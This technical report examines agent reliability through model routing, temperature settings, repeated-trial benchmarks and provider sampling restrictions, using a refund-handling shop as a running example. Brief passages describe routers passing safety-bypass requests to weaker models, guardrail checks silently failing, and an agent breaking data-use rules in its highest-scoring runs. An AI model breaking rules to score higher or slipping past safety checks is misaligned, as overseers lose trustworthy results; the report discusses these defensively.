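In an invented example, 15% of the shop's tickets are open-ended. The narrow model is right on 97% of routine tickets and 60% of open-ended ones, while the general model is right on 90% of each kind. A router sends 97% of routine tickets to the narrow model and 95% of open-ended tickets to the general one.

| System | Routine tickets | Open-ended tickets | All tickets | Mistakes in 10,000 |
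|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model only | 97.0% | 60.0% | 91.5% | 855 |
| General model only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| Both, with this router | 96.8% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 445 |
| Both, with a perfect router | 97.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 405 |

The router sends 330 of the 10,000 tickets to the wrong model, but this causes only about 40 extra mistakes because that model often answers correctly anyway. Accuracy falls by 30 points when open-ended tickets go to the narrow model, but by only 7 points when routine tickets go to the general model. If the router gives a ticket a probability q of being open-ended, it should therefore choose the general model whenever 0.30q is greater than 0.07(1 − q), or when q is above about 19%. A threshold of 50% would leave too many open-ended tickets with the narrow model.

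If the router were somewhat worse and routed only 91.7% of each kind of ticket correctly, overall accuracy would still be 95.1%. The Gemma models classified intent correctly at that same 91.7% rate in the home-automation test.

A smaller difference between the models matters much more. If the narrow model were right on 85% of open-ended tickets instead of 60%, it would reach 95.2% overall on its own, and adding the router and the general model would raise this only to 95.7%. The shop should measure both models on both kinds of ticket before it builds a router.

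Dividing the work may still save money. The assumed router sends 17% of tickets to the general model. If that model costs 20 times as much per ticket as the narrow one, the average ticket costs about a fifth of what it would with the general model alone.

### Tests of routers

Early routers mostly chose between a small model and a large one. FrugalGPT tried models in order from small to large, and RouteLLM (2024) learned to choose a model from people's preferences between answers. Sharma and Mehta report that a cascade such as FrugalGPT can approach the best model's accuracy at about 98% lower cost. Later comparisons are less favourable to routers.

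Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods on shared data from 33 models and 21 datasets. Several, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model or save money without losing accuracy. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average accuracies for the part of the test that used a pool of 20 small models.

| How the system picks a model | Average accuracy |
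|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, the weakest router | 61.3% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| Avengers, the strongest router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, known afterwards | 73.1% |
| Any model that got the question right, known afterwards | 91.6% |

The strongest router, which groups similar questions together and doesn't train a neural network, gained 3.9 points over the best single model. Choosing a model only by the dataset each question came from would have gained 5.1 points, so the router probably did little more than sort questions into subjects such as mathematics and programming.

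The last row overstates what any router could achieve. Like pass@k, it counts a question as solved if even one of the 20 models got it right, perhaps by luck. Lu and colleagues checked for luck in their own benchmark of nine models by asking each question ten times and using the majority result. The ideal router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so chance variation between runs explains little of the gap in that benchmark. Repeating the questions does not rule out luck entirely, because a model could guess the same right answer every time.

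Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found the same limit. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and the simple method of choosing the model that did best on similar past questions came within 0.4 points of the leader every time. The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below ideal routing.

The routers did worst on questions that only a few models could answer. On four of the five benchmarks, these questions made up 9% to 16% of the total but accounted for more than half of the gap. The routers had mostly learned which models were strong on average and kept choosing those. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the router see part of a model's answer, as a cascade already does.

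For the shop, this means a router can probably sort tickets by kind, but probably can't tell which of two similar models will be right on a particular ticket. Sorting by kind is enough for the refund example, as long as the open-ended tickets look different from the routine ones. A ticket that looks routine but contains an unusual claim would be hard to route correctly. Li and colleagues also found that adding more models brought diminishing returns and that a few carefully chosen models could do better, so the shop has little reason to use more than two or three.

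To train a router, the shop also has to run every model on every training ticket and have someone grade the results. With two models and 10,000 tickets, that is 20,000 graded decisions. The shop would have to repeat part of this work whenever it replaced a model.

### Few direct tests of the creative split

Few experiments directly test separating creative from routine work. The two-call procedure in *Gacha Decoding* separates planning from writing, but both are parts of a creative task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trains a router to pick models that give varied answers, but includes no routine task. The home-automation study compared models on each kind of call, but didn't compare a system that mixes models with one that uses a single model.

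The evidence for dividing work between models is therefore indirect. It shows that models differ in what they do well, that routers can recognise broad kinds of work, and that narrow training can damage other skills. A convincing test would run a single-model agent and a two-model agent several times each on the same tickets, and score the decisions and the replies separately.

The shop may be able to use one model for both steps, calling it once with a prompt for the decision and again with a prompt for the reply. If the shop fine-tuned the model with LoRA, it can switch the adapter on for the decision and off for the reply. This costs less to maintain than two models and would make a good baseline for any test of dividing the work between models.

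### Errors at the handover

A router can make an agent less repeatable even when each model is perfectly repeatable. Suppose the narrow model always grants a refund for a certain borderline ticket and the general model always refuses it. If the router randomly sends the ticket to each model half the time, the customer has a 50% chance of a refund. A router that always uses its top choice removes most of this variation for identical tickets, but a small change in wording can still switch the model. The route may also change partway through a conversation as the customer adds details. The shop can limit this by allowing only one change, from the narrow model to the general one, and by saving the route with each decision.

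Routing can also weaken safety. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a test in which routers trained on people's preferences gave weaker, less safe models some requests meant to bypass a model's safety rules. The routers had judged the requests by category. A fraudulent refund request written to look routine could reach the shop's weakest model in the same way.

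Information can get lost between models. Suppose the narrow model refuses a request because it came 40 days after delivery, but passes on only the word "refuse". Without the reason, the general model may invent one, apologise for the wrong thing or even promise a refund. To prevent this, the shop's code should pass on the decision, the policy rule, the sum, the relevant dates and the customer's message.

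Even rare errors of this kind can cancel much of the benefit. If 1% of replies misreport a correct decision, the example system's accuracy falls from 95.5% to 94.6%, which removes almost a quarter of its gain over the narrow model. If the narrow model were already right on 85% of open-ended tickets, the same error rate would remove the whole gain.

The shop should therefore check creative output before anything acts on it. The simplest protection is to give the model that writes replies no access to the refund tool, so a badly worded reply can't trigger a refund. Code can copy the sum and the decision from the stored record into the reply, and the model can write the text around them. A program can then reject any reply that mentions a different sum or date. Vague promises such as "we'll make this right" are harder for it to catch, so a second model or a person may need to read replies to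 open-ended complaints.

When the general model makes the decision itself, its choice should go through the same checks as the narrow model's. For payment tools, Sharma and Mehta recommend having a second model review each proposed call, or sending the call to a person when the uncertainty or policy risk is above a threshold. A second model is a weaker safeguard if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, so the shop should test it on decisions already known to be wrong. Sharma and Mehta's measure of success wouldn't reveal a refund to the wrong customer, because it checks only that the output has the right format and the tool runs without an error.

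## Repeated trials of whole agents

Researchers measure how consistent an agent is over a whole job by giving it the same task many times and comparing the runs. These trials show that temperature zero can make short jobs almost repeatable but does much less for long ones, and that disagreement between runs is a useful sign of error, which is missing when an agent always behaves the same way.

### Ten runs of 200 questions

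Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, built an agent with three tools to search for documents, retrieve one and submit an answer. Each of the 200 questions required facts from two paragraphs mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. Four models attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

In ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 2.3 different sequences of actions on average, GPT-5 took 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Difficulty explains part of this gap, because hard questions cause both more varied actions and more errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between varied actions and errors remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

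### Temperature zero on short and long jobs

Mehta also ran 20 of the questions five times at each of three temperatures.

| Model | Sequences, T = 0 | Sequences, T = 0.3 | Sequences, T = 0.7 | Accuracy, T = 0 | Accuracy, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |

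At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini took the same actions in all five runs of every question, while Llama still varied. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the four models, but the sample is so small that each question is worth 5 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a real effect. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o gained 9 points at temperature zero.

These jobs took only four or five steps on average. Bjarnason and colleagues tested much longer ones, using 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, ten times at each model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero, or 60,000 runs in total. The standard deviation of a model's total score across ten runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and it was never smaller at temperature zero. If the results on individual tasks had become much more repeatable, the totals would have varied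 less. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the result was the same in all six combinations of model and harness.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, still within the first 1% of the run. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

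Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of the models on their own vLLM servers. A batch-invariant server should prevent this kind of divergence if the tools also return identical results every time.

Temperature zero also made DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for programming, much less accurate. In the harness used for that training, it solved 34.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 19.2% at zero. The original Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% at its recommended temperature and 22.3% at zero. The fine-tuned model scored about 10 points higher than the original at the recommended settings but 3 points lower at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Loops could also have contributed to the drop. The third model, Devstral-2, showed no significant change. A team that plans to fine-tune a model and lower its temperature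 should test the two changes together, because lowering the temperature can cancel the benefit of fine-tuning.

### Same steps, different details

Two runs of an agent can call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured variation in the sequence of tools separately from variation in the arguments. Six models, now fairly old, each did 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so they added no variation.

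The order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the arguments passed to the tools averaged 0.69. The final messages matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered the similarity of the arguments to 0.52, from 0.72 for clear requests. The choice of model had no significant effect on the similarity of the arguments.

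Models failed more often on tasks where the order of their tool calls varied more. They were right 90% of the time on the tasks where their order was most stable and 61% on the rest. Variation in the arguments didn't predict failure, but the arguments that varied were mostly search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages. This gives the shop little reassurance about refund calls, where the amount is also an argument and a different amount is usually a mistake.

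About 60% of the first differences appeared in the first two steps, so comparing those two calls with a known good run would catch many of them early. Mehta's results suggest this depends on the model. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, but Claude's and GPT-5's had on only 4% to 6%.

An agent that takes the same steps each time it is rerun on a ticket may still follow a different procedure on similar tickets. For example, a refund agent might always check the customer's identity first for kettles and last for toasters. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats consistency across similar tasks as a separate property, which retries of one task can't measure.

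### Consistent errors and agreement between runs

Mehta counted an error as consistent if the model used at most two sequences of actions on a question and its most common answer was wrong. Claude made consistent errors on 10% of the questions and Llama on 5.5%. Claude also made fewer errors overall, so consistent errors made up 61% of its errors, compared with 25% of Llama's. Claude, which had the steadiest behavior, therefore had a larger share of errors that running it again wouldn't reveal.

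The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because about 30% of the consistent errors on the hardest questions were acceptable answers that the scoring program had rejected, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Only one person judged which answers were acceptable.

The table shows two ways of using three runs. One takes a majority vote, and the other answers only if all three runs agree.

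| Model | One run | Vote among three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most 2 points. With ten runs, Llama's gain rose to 4.4 points and Gemini did slightly worse than with a single run. Mehta's explanation is that the agent doesn't recover from an early wrong search, so several runs make the same mistake and outvote the right answer.

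Answering only when the runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. The gain comes from leaving out questions on which the model is less reliable, not from correcting answers. If Claude's figures applied to 10,000 refund tickets, running the agent once per ticket would produce 1,850 mistakes. The agreement rule would accept 6,180 tickets, with about 750 mistakes among them, and send 3,820 to staff. Staff would then check about 2,700 tickets that the agent would have decided correctly in order to prevent 1,100 mistakes. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong payment costs much more than a manual check.

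The rule barely helped Gemini, whose three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, compared with about 7% for the other models. A shop would have to measure this rate on its own tickets before trusting agreement between runs.

### Losing the warning signal

Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs can disagree. In the small temperature test, Claude took identical actions at temperature zero on all 20 questions and still got 15% of its answers wrong. If its answers were identical too, a rule requiring three matching answers would have accepted all of these errors. Fine-tuning could also make agreement less informative, by raising the probability the model assigns to its remaining mistakes as well as to its correct decisions.

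A setting can also unintentionally remove the variation between runs that would signal uncertainty. Mehta's service for Gemini at first produced the same actions in more than 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. The runs began to vary only after Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. An operator unaware of this could have taken the identical runs as a sign that the model was confident.

The shop could try to keep both consistency and the warning by taking the decision from a run at temperature zero and checking it with three more runs at 0.7. Those three would have access only to read tools, and the shop would send the ticket to staff if any of them disagreed with the decision. Mehta didn't test this arrangement, which would cost about four times as much as a single run.

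Asking the agent how confident it is would take less compute than repeated runs, but it worked badly in Mehta's comparison. Disagreement between runs ranked a failed question as riskier than a successful one 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, while the model's stated confidence did so 48% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Newer models may do better. Rabanser and colleagues found that stated confidence has come to match actual success rates more closely and, on *τ-bench*, to separate successes from failures better.

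### Success on every attempt

The original *τ-bench* study in 2024 showed how quickly success rates fall when every attempt has to succeed. GPT-4o completed about 60% of the customer-service tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was 25%.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive current results in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and had 18 models attempt each one 20 times. A program checks that the agent made the right changes to the database and no others. *GRADUS* (2026) gives results for *τ²-bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on long business jobs.

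| Test | Model | One attempt | All attempts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 |
| *GRADUS* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% | 3 |
| *GRADUS* | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% | 3 |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% | 3 |
| *BizAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 26.0% | 3 |

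The tests differ in difficulty and in the number of attempts, so only results from the same test are comparable.

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by about 9 points on a single attempt at the business tasks, but by about 30 points when all 20 attempts had to succeed. A company that compared only their average success rates would greatly underestimate the second gap. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so most of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do.

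Many of the failed attempts ended normally, after valid tool calls that changed the database, so the shop can't rely on an error message when a refund goes wrong. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running software and checked whether each repair lasted, for example after a restart. The best agent passed on 64.3% of attempts, though the test has only 20 tasks.

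A trained agent and a general one can also have similar average success but differ in how consistently they succeed. *GRADUS* reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 89% on *τ²-bench*, almost level with Claude Opus 4.5, but its pass^3 was 78% against Claude's 82%. On a second test, the trained agent's pass^3 was higher, at 71% against 64%. A specialised agent can therefore be either more or less dependable than a leading general model.

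### How many runs a comparison needs

Chance can easily hide the effect of changing the temperature or retraining the model. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on their 500 tasks, a typical comparison needs about 9 complete runs of each version to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. A single run of each may be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

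A test with only one task needs many more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared two combinations using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

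Repeated runs also expose rare violations. The agent broke the rules on using the data in 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. Such violations would probably not appear in a handful of runs, and anyone who kept the highest-scoring program from a larger set could easily choose one that broke the rules.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into twelve measures. Four cover how consistent an agent's outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and resource use are across repeated trials. Three cover robustness, which is how much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request. The other five cover stated confidence and broken rules.

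They applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

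Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an online table of the results, gives the top-ranked agent an outcome consistency of 0.77. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all outcomes match, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. An average of 0.77 therefore means that all five outcomes matched on between 64% and 76% of tasks. An agent with 32% accuracy scored 0.69, while one with 81% accuracy scored 0.65. Much of the less accurate agent's consistency probably came from tasks it failed every time.

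The robustness measures have a similar weakness. They compare only total accuracy, so they miss decisions that change in opposite directions and cancel out.

On *τ-bench*, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This supports having code calculate the refund wherever possible, although recent models broke fewer rules overall.

### Variation from customers, tools and data

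An agent that always gives the same response to the same input will still produce varied results if its input varies. Customers explain themselves differently, tools fail and records change. Lowering the temperature doesn't affect these sources of variation. Training can teach an agent to handle them better, but it can't remove them.

When different wordings lead to different top choices, lowering the temperature makes the results depend more on the customer, an effect that can be measured by splitting the variance. Suppose half of the customers making the same claim state the delivery date clearly and half vaguely. At temperature 1, the agent decides 95% of the clear requests and 35% of the vague ones correctly, or 65% overall. The variance of a right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p), which here is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Of this, 0.1375 comes from the agent's random choices and 0.09 from the difference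 between the two kinds of request.

If a single draw determines each decision, temperature zero makes the agent right on every clear request and wrong on every vague one. The variance from the agent itself falls to zero, but the variance from differences between customers rises to 0.25. Average accuracy falls to 50%, and the chance that three customers in a row get the right decision falls from 27% to 12.5%.

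*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varied the requests and the tools separately across 20 tasks, including customer support and online orders. It mostly used Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Rewording the requests and adding distracting details or corrections lowered success from 96.9% to 88.1%. Injecting tool faults, such as timeouts and incomplete responses, lowered success by 7.5 points for a simple agent and by 10 points for one that reflects on its failures before trying again. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52.

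Each task ran only twice under each condition, so these figures are rough. With newer models and more runs, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but many still lost accuracy when someone reworded the request. Variation in how customers word their requests is therefore probably a bigger risk to the refund agent than an occasional timeout.

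*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clearer instructions improved both success and reliability, but that agents could still choose different plans for a well-specified task.

Most pass^k results combine several of these sources of variation. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt and fix the simulated customer's first message but not the later replies, so differences in those replies may explain some of Claude Opus 5's fall from 66.5% to 47.5%. Changes on a provider's servers can also add variation, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't try to control for them. They could rule out their scoring as a major cause, because rerunning a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, while whole runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107.

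The shop can separate the sources of variation by adding them one at a time. It would first replay saved conversations with recorded tool results, so that any variation comes from the model and its server. It would then let a simulated customer reply freely, and finally connect working tools and inject faults. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests analysing such trials by splitting the total variance into components. This can also show when an agent that seems better overall is better only on certain tasks.

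An agent should sometimes respond differently to the same message. If a customer asks for a refund on day 29 and sends the same message again on day 31, the shop's policy requires a different decision. A refusal may also become a refund after a courier corrects the delivery date. An engineer who reruns old tickets therefore has to freeze the date and the order records along with the customer's message, or these correct changes will look like inconsistency.

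## What providers permit and what operators do

An operator that rents its model from a provider can use only the settings the provider accepts. By late 2026, Anthropic and Google had stopped letting customers set the temperature on new models, and OpenAI allowed it only on models that can run without reasoning. OpenAI was also closing its fine-tuning service. The providers recommend clear instructions, effort levels and fixed output formats instead, but these remove only some of an agent's unpredictability.

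### Temperature on Claude, Gemini and GPT-6

Anthropic restricted temperature in two steps. Claude Opus 4.1, launched in August 2025, accepted temperature or top-p but not both in one request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept this rule. The second step came with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 according to Kim's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic says in its migration guide that Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 follow the same rule.

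Anthropic gives little explanation in the guide. It recommends prompting to guide the model, and tells customers who relied on temperature 0 for determinism that this setting "never guaranteed identical outputs". The 80 different answers about Richard Feynman confirm this, but temperature 0 can still be useful. In Larsen's test, refusals were much more consistent at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, and Opus 5 customers can no longer choose the lower setting. Anthropic may also have wanted to stop customers from using settings that make reasoning models loop, but it doesn't mention this.

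Google had advised customers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k that customers send, and it says future generations will return an error instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists that model's release date as 21 July 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash also ignores these settings, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

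OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Neither the flagship GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol offers "none", so neither accepts a temperature.

| Model | Custom temperature | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Error | Off unless requested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Error | On, can be turned off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Error | On, can be turned off except at the top two effort levels |
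| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error | Always on |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Minimal to high |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ignored | Low to high |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Can be turned off |

The shop can therefore run only the last three models in the table at temperature zero, and only without reasoning. That may be enough for a clear ticket, especially if code has already counted the days since delivery, but it is a poor fit for a complaint that requires reasoning.

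The same OpenAI rule removes token probabilities when reasoning is on. The shop then can't see whether the agent chose "refund" with a probability of 99% or 51%, and has to estimate the probability by running the agent on the same ticket several times.

An agent can be reliable even when its operator can't change the temperature. In Li and colleagues' test of business tasks, Claude Opus 5 was far more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B, although it can only run at its default temperature. The test can't show whether a lower temperature would have made Claude Opus 5 even more consistent.

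### Rejected and ignored settings

An error is inconvenient, but the operator can see from it that something has changed and the code needs fixing. On a developer forum, one customer complained in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that the upgrade had "more gotchas than the announcement implied", including the rejected sampling settings.

An ignored setting is more dangerous because requests that include it still succeed. Suppose the shop runs its agent on an older Gemini model at temperature zero and then switches to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Its requests still set the temperature to zero, but the new model samples at 1.0. Decisions that used to be the same every time may now vary, while the shop's logs still record a temperature of zero.

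A company between the operator and the provider can ignore a temperature setting that the provider would reject with an error. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers' models, removes the temperature from requests to Claude Opus 4.7 so that they succeed. It does the same for Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The reseller APIYI found that its two official routes to GPT-6 Astra rejected a temperature setting, while a third accepted and ignored it. A reseller's own test is weak evidence about OpenAI, but this one shows why an operator should check each route separately.

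Researchers can run into the same problem. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) sent graduate economics problems to 38 models through OpenRouter, with five calls per question at temperature zero. Any model for which OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting would have run at its default temperature. The study's consistency scores therefore measure what customers get through OpenRouter, and are only a rough guide to what temperature zero does.

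The shop can test whether its temperature setting has any effect by asking for the opening of a story 20 times at temperature zero. If the setting works, most of the openings should share at least their first few words, even on a server that isn't fully deterministic. If they differ from the start, the model is probably sampling at its default temperature.

Sometimes software that the operator didn't write sets the temperature. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that adds safety checks to an application, some of which ask a language model whether a message is acceptable. To make these checks repeatable, the toolkit set their temperature to 0.001. OpenAI's reasoning models rejected requests with that setting, so the checks couldn't run. A shop that uses such a check should hold the ticket when the check fails, because letting it through would remove the protection without anyone noticing.

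LiteLLM, a program that translates requests between providers, recognised OpenAI's newer reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5". Older versions therefore didn't apply the right rules to GPT-6 Astra, and customers needed an updated release.

### What the fixed defaults do to a decision

Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.6 Flash's defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. With these settings, a decision is fully repeatable if it has a probability of at least 95%, because top-p then drops all the other options. The table applies this to the late refund request from the fine-tuning example, assuming the model states its decision in one token and writes nothing before it.

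| Model | Top decision before top-p | Top decision after top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| After five updates | 87.7% | 91.1% |
| Trained until "refuse" leads by 6 | 99.5% | 100% |

The untrained model's two most likely decisions add up to only 91% probability, so top-p keeps all three and the model gains nothing. After five updates, top-p removes the least likely decision, and after full training it removes everything except "refuse". The fixed settings therefore work much like a low temperature on clear tickets but leave nearly all of the randomness in place on close calls.

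This protection is weaker when the model reasons before it answers, because a long chain of thought contains points where two words are almost equally likely, and top-p keeps both as options. Two runs can then reason differently and reach different decisions, and each decision looks nearly certain by the time the model states it.

### Clearer instructions

Google tells customers who want more determinism to write a system instruction with explicit rules for their use case, and Anthropic also recommends prompting. Unlike temperature, an instruction can change which decision the model ranks first, so it can correct a consistent error. If the agent counts the 30 days from the order date, a sentence telling it to count from delivery may fix every affected ticket.

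An instruction can also make a decision more repeatable by widening the gap between the scores. Suppose "refuse" scores 1 higher than "refund", which gives it a probability of 73% at temperature 1. If a clearer rule widens the gap to 4, the probability rises to 98%. Dividing the temperature by four would have had the same effect. An operator can calculate how a lower temperature changes the odds, but has to test a new instruction to find out how it changes them.

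Akimitsu's experiment gives some evidence on how a small change to the prompt affects accuracy and consistency. Half of the prompts asked for a complete explanation, and half of the problems contained an irrelevant passage. The consistency index is 1 if the model gives the same answer in all five calls, and it drops by 0.2 each time the answer changes.

| Version of the problem | Correct answers | Consistency index |
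|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| Original, explanation requested | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| Irrelevant passage | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Irrelevant passage, explanation requested | 49.1% | 0.869 |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points and adding an irrelevant passage lowered it by 12 to 13 points, but consistency hardly changed in either case. An operator that monitored only whether its agent repeated its answers would have missed both changes in accuracy. Akimitsu also found that models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers.

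The experiment tested a general request for an explanation, so it provides little evidence about the explicit rules that Google recommends. Larsen found that refusals were least stable where the rules were unclear, which indirectly supports using explicit rules. None of the providers' guides includes a measurement of how much explicit rules improve a model's repeatability.

The shop's rules also need to spell out the cases it has in mind. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 and doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to another. Anthropic recommends this for work that needs predictable behaviour. But if the shop's prompt allows late refunds for faulty kettles and doesn't mention toasters, a literal model may refuse a late refund for a faulty toaster.

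### Effort and thinking levels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, with named levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic and OpenAI call this setting "effort", and Google calls it the "thinking level". OpenRouter describes effort as the remaining control on Sonnet 5, and Google Cloud lists the thinking level among the ways to "control determinism".

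The reasoning level affects repeatability less directly than temperature does. Each extra token is another chance for two runs to diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 is a choice that leads to a different decision. A 500-token chain of thought then has a 5% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 5,000-token chain has a 39% chance. But longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to notice and correct a mistake, so the highest level may be more consistent on hard tickets and the lowest on easy ones. The providers publish no figures that would settle this.

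A low level can also change what an agent does. Anthropic recommends two levels for agents, both above medium, and says that Opus 4.7 uses tools substantially more at those levels. It warns that low effort risks shallow reasoning on moderately complex tasks. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google recommends the minimal level for classification and routing, but medium or high for agents that call tools, so that they don't stop using the tools too early. A refund agent on a low setting might decide without looking up the delivery date, so the shop should count missing lookups as well as wrong decisions when it compares levels.

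The meaning of an effort level also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium as the default effort, where Opus 5 used high, and says the new model tends to think more per turn at the same level. A temperature of 0.2 applies the same calculation on any model, but the effect of "medium" depends on how the provider trained the model. Anthropic tells customers to test the levels again after an upgrade.

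### Structured output and why a valid answer can be wrong

For structured output, the operator supplies a schema, for example one that requires a decision field with the value "refund", "refuse" or "hand over". Before each token, the serving program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the scores of all the others so low that their probability is zero, and the remaining probabilities then add up to 100%:

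p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of p over the allowed tokens)

Suppose the model would most likely begin by asking the customer a question, and the schema doesn't allow that.

| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a question | 40% | 0% |
| Refund | 35% | 58.3% |
| Refuse | 15% | 25.0% |
| Hand over | 10% | 16.7% |

The answer now always has a valid format, but the model makes a decision where it would probably have asked for more information. Blocking also leaves "refund" still 7/3 times as likely as "refuse". Google Cloud's claim that a schema helps control determinism is therefore right about the format, but a customer would be wrong to apply it to the decision.

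The shop can reduce the harm by adding "needs information" to the permitted values. It can also let code build a different schema for each ticket. If the code finds that a request came 40 days after delivery and no one has reported a fault, it can leave "refund" out of the list, so the model can't grant one. This is a stronger guarantee than any temperature setting can provide, but it depends on the dates being correct and on someone having recorded any fault.

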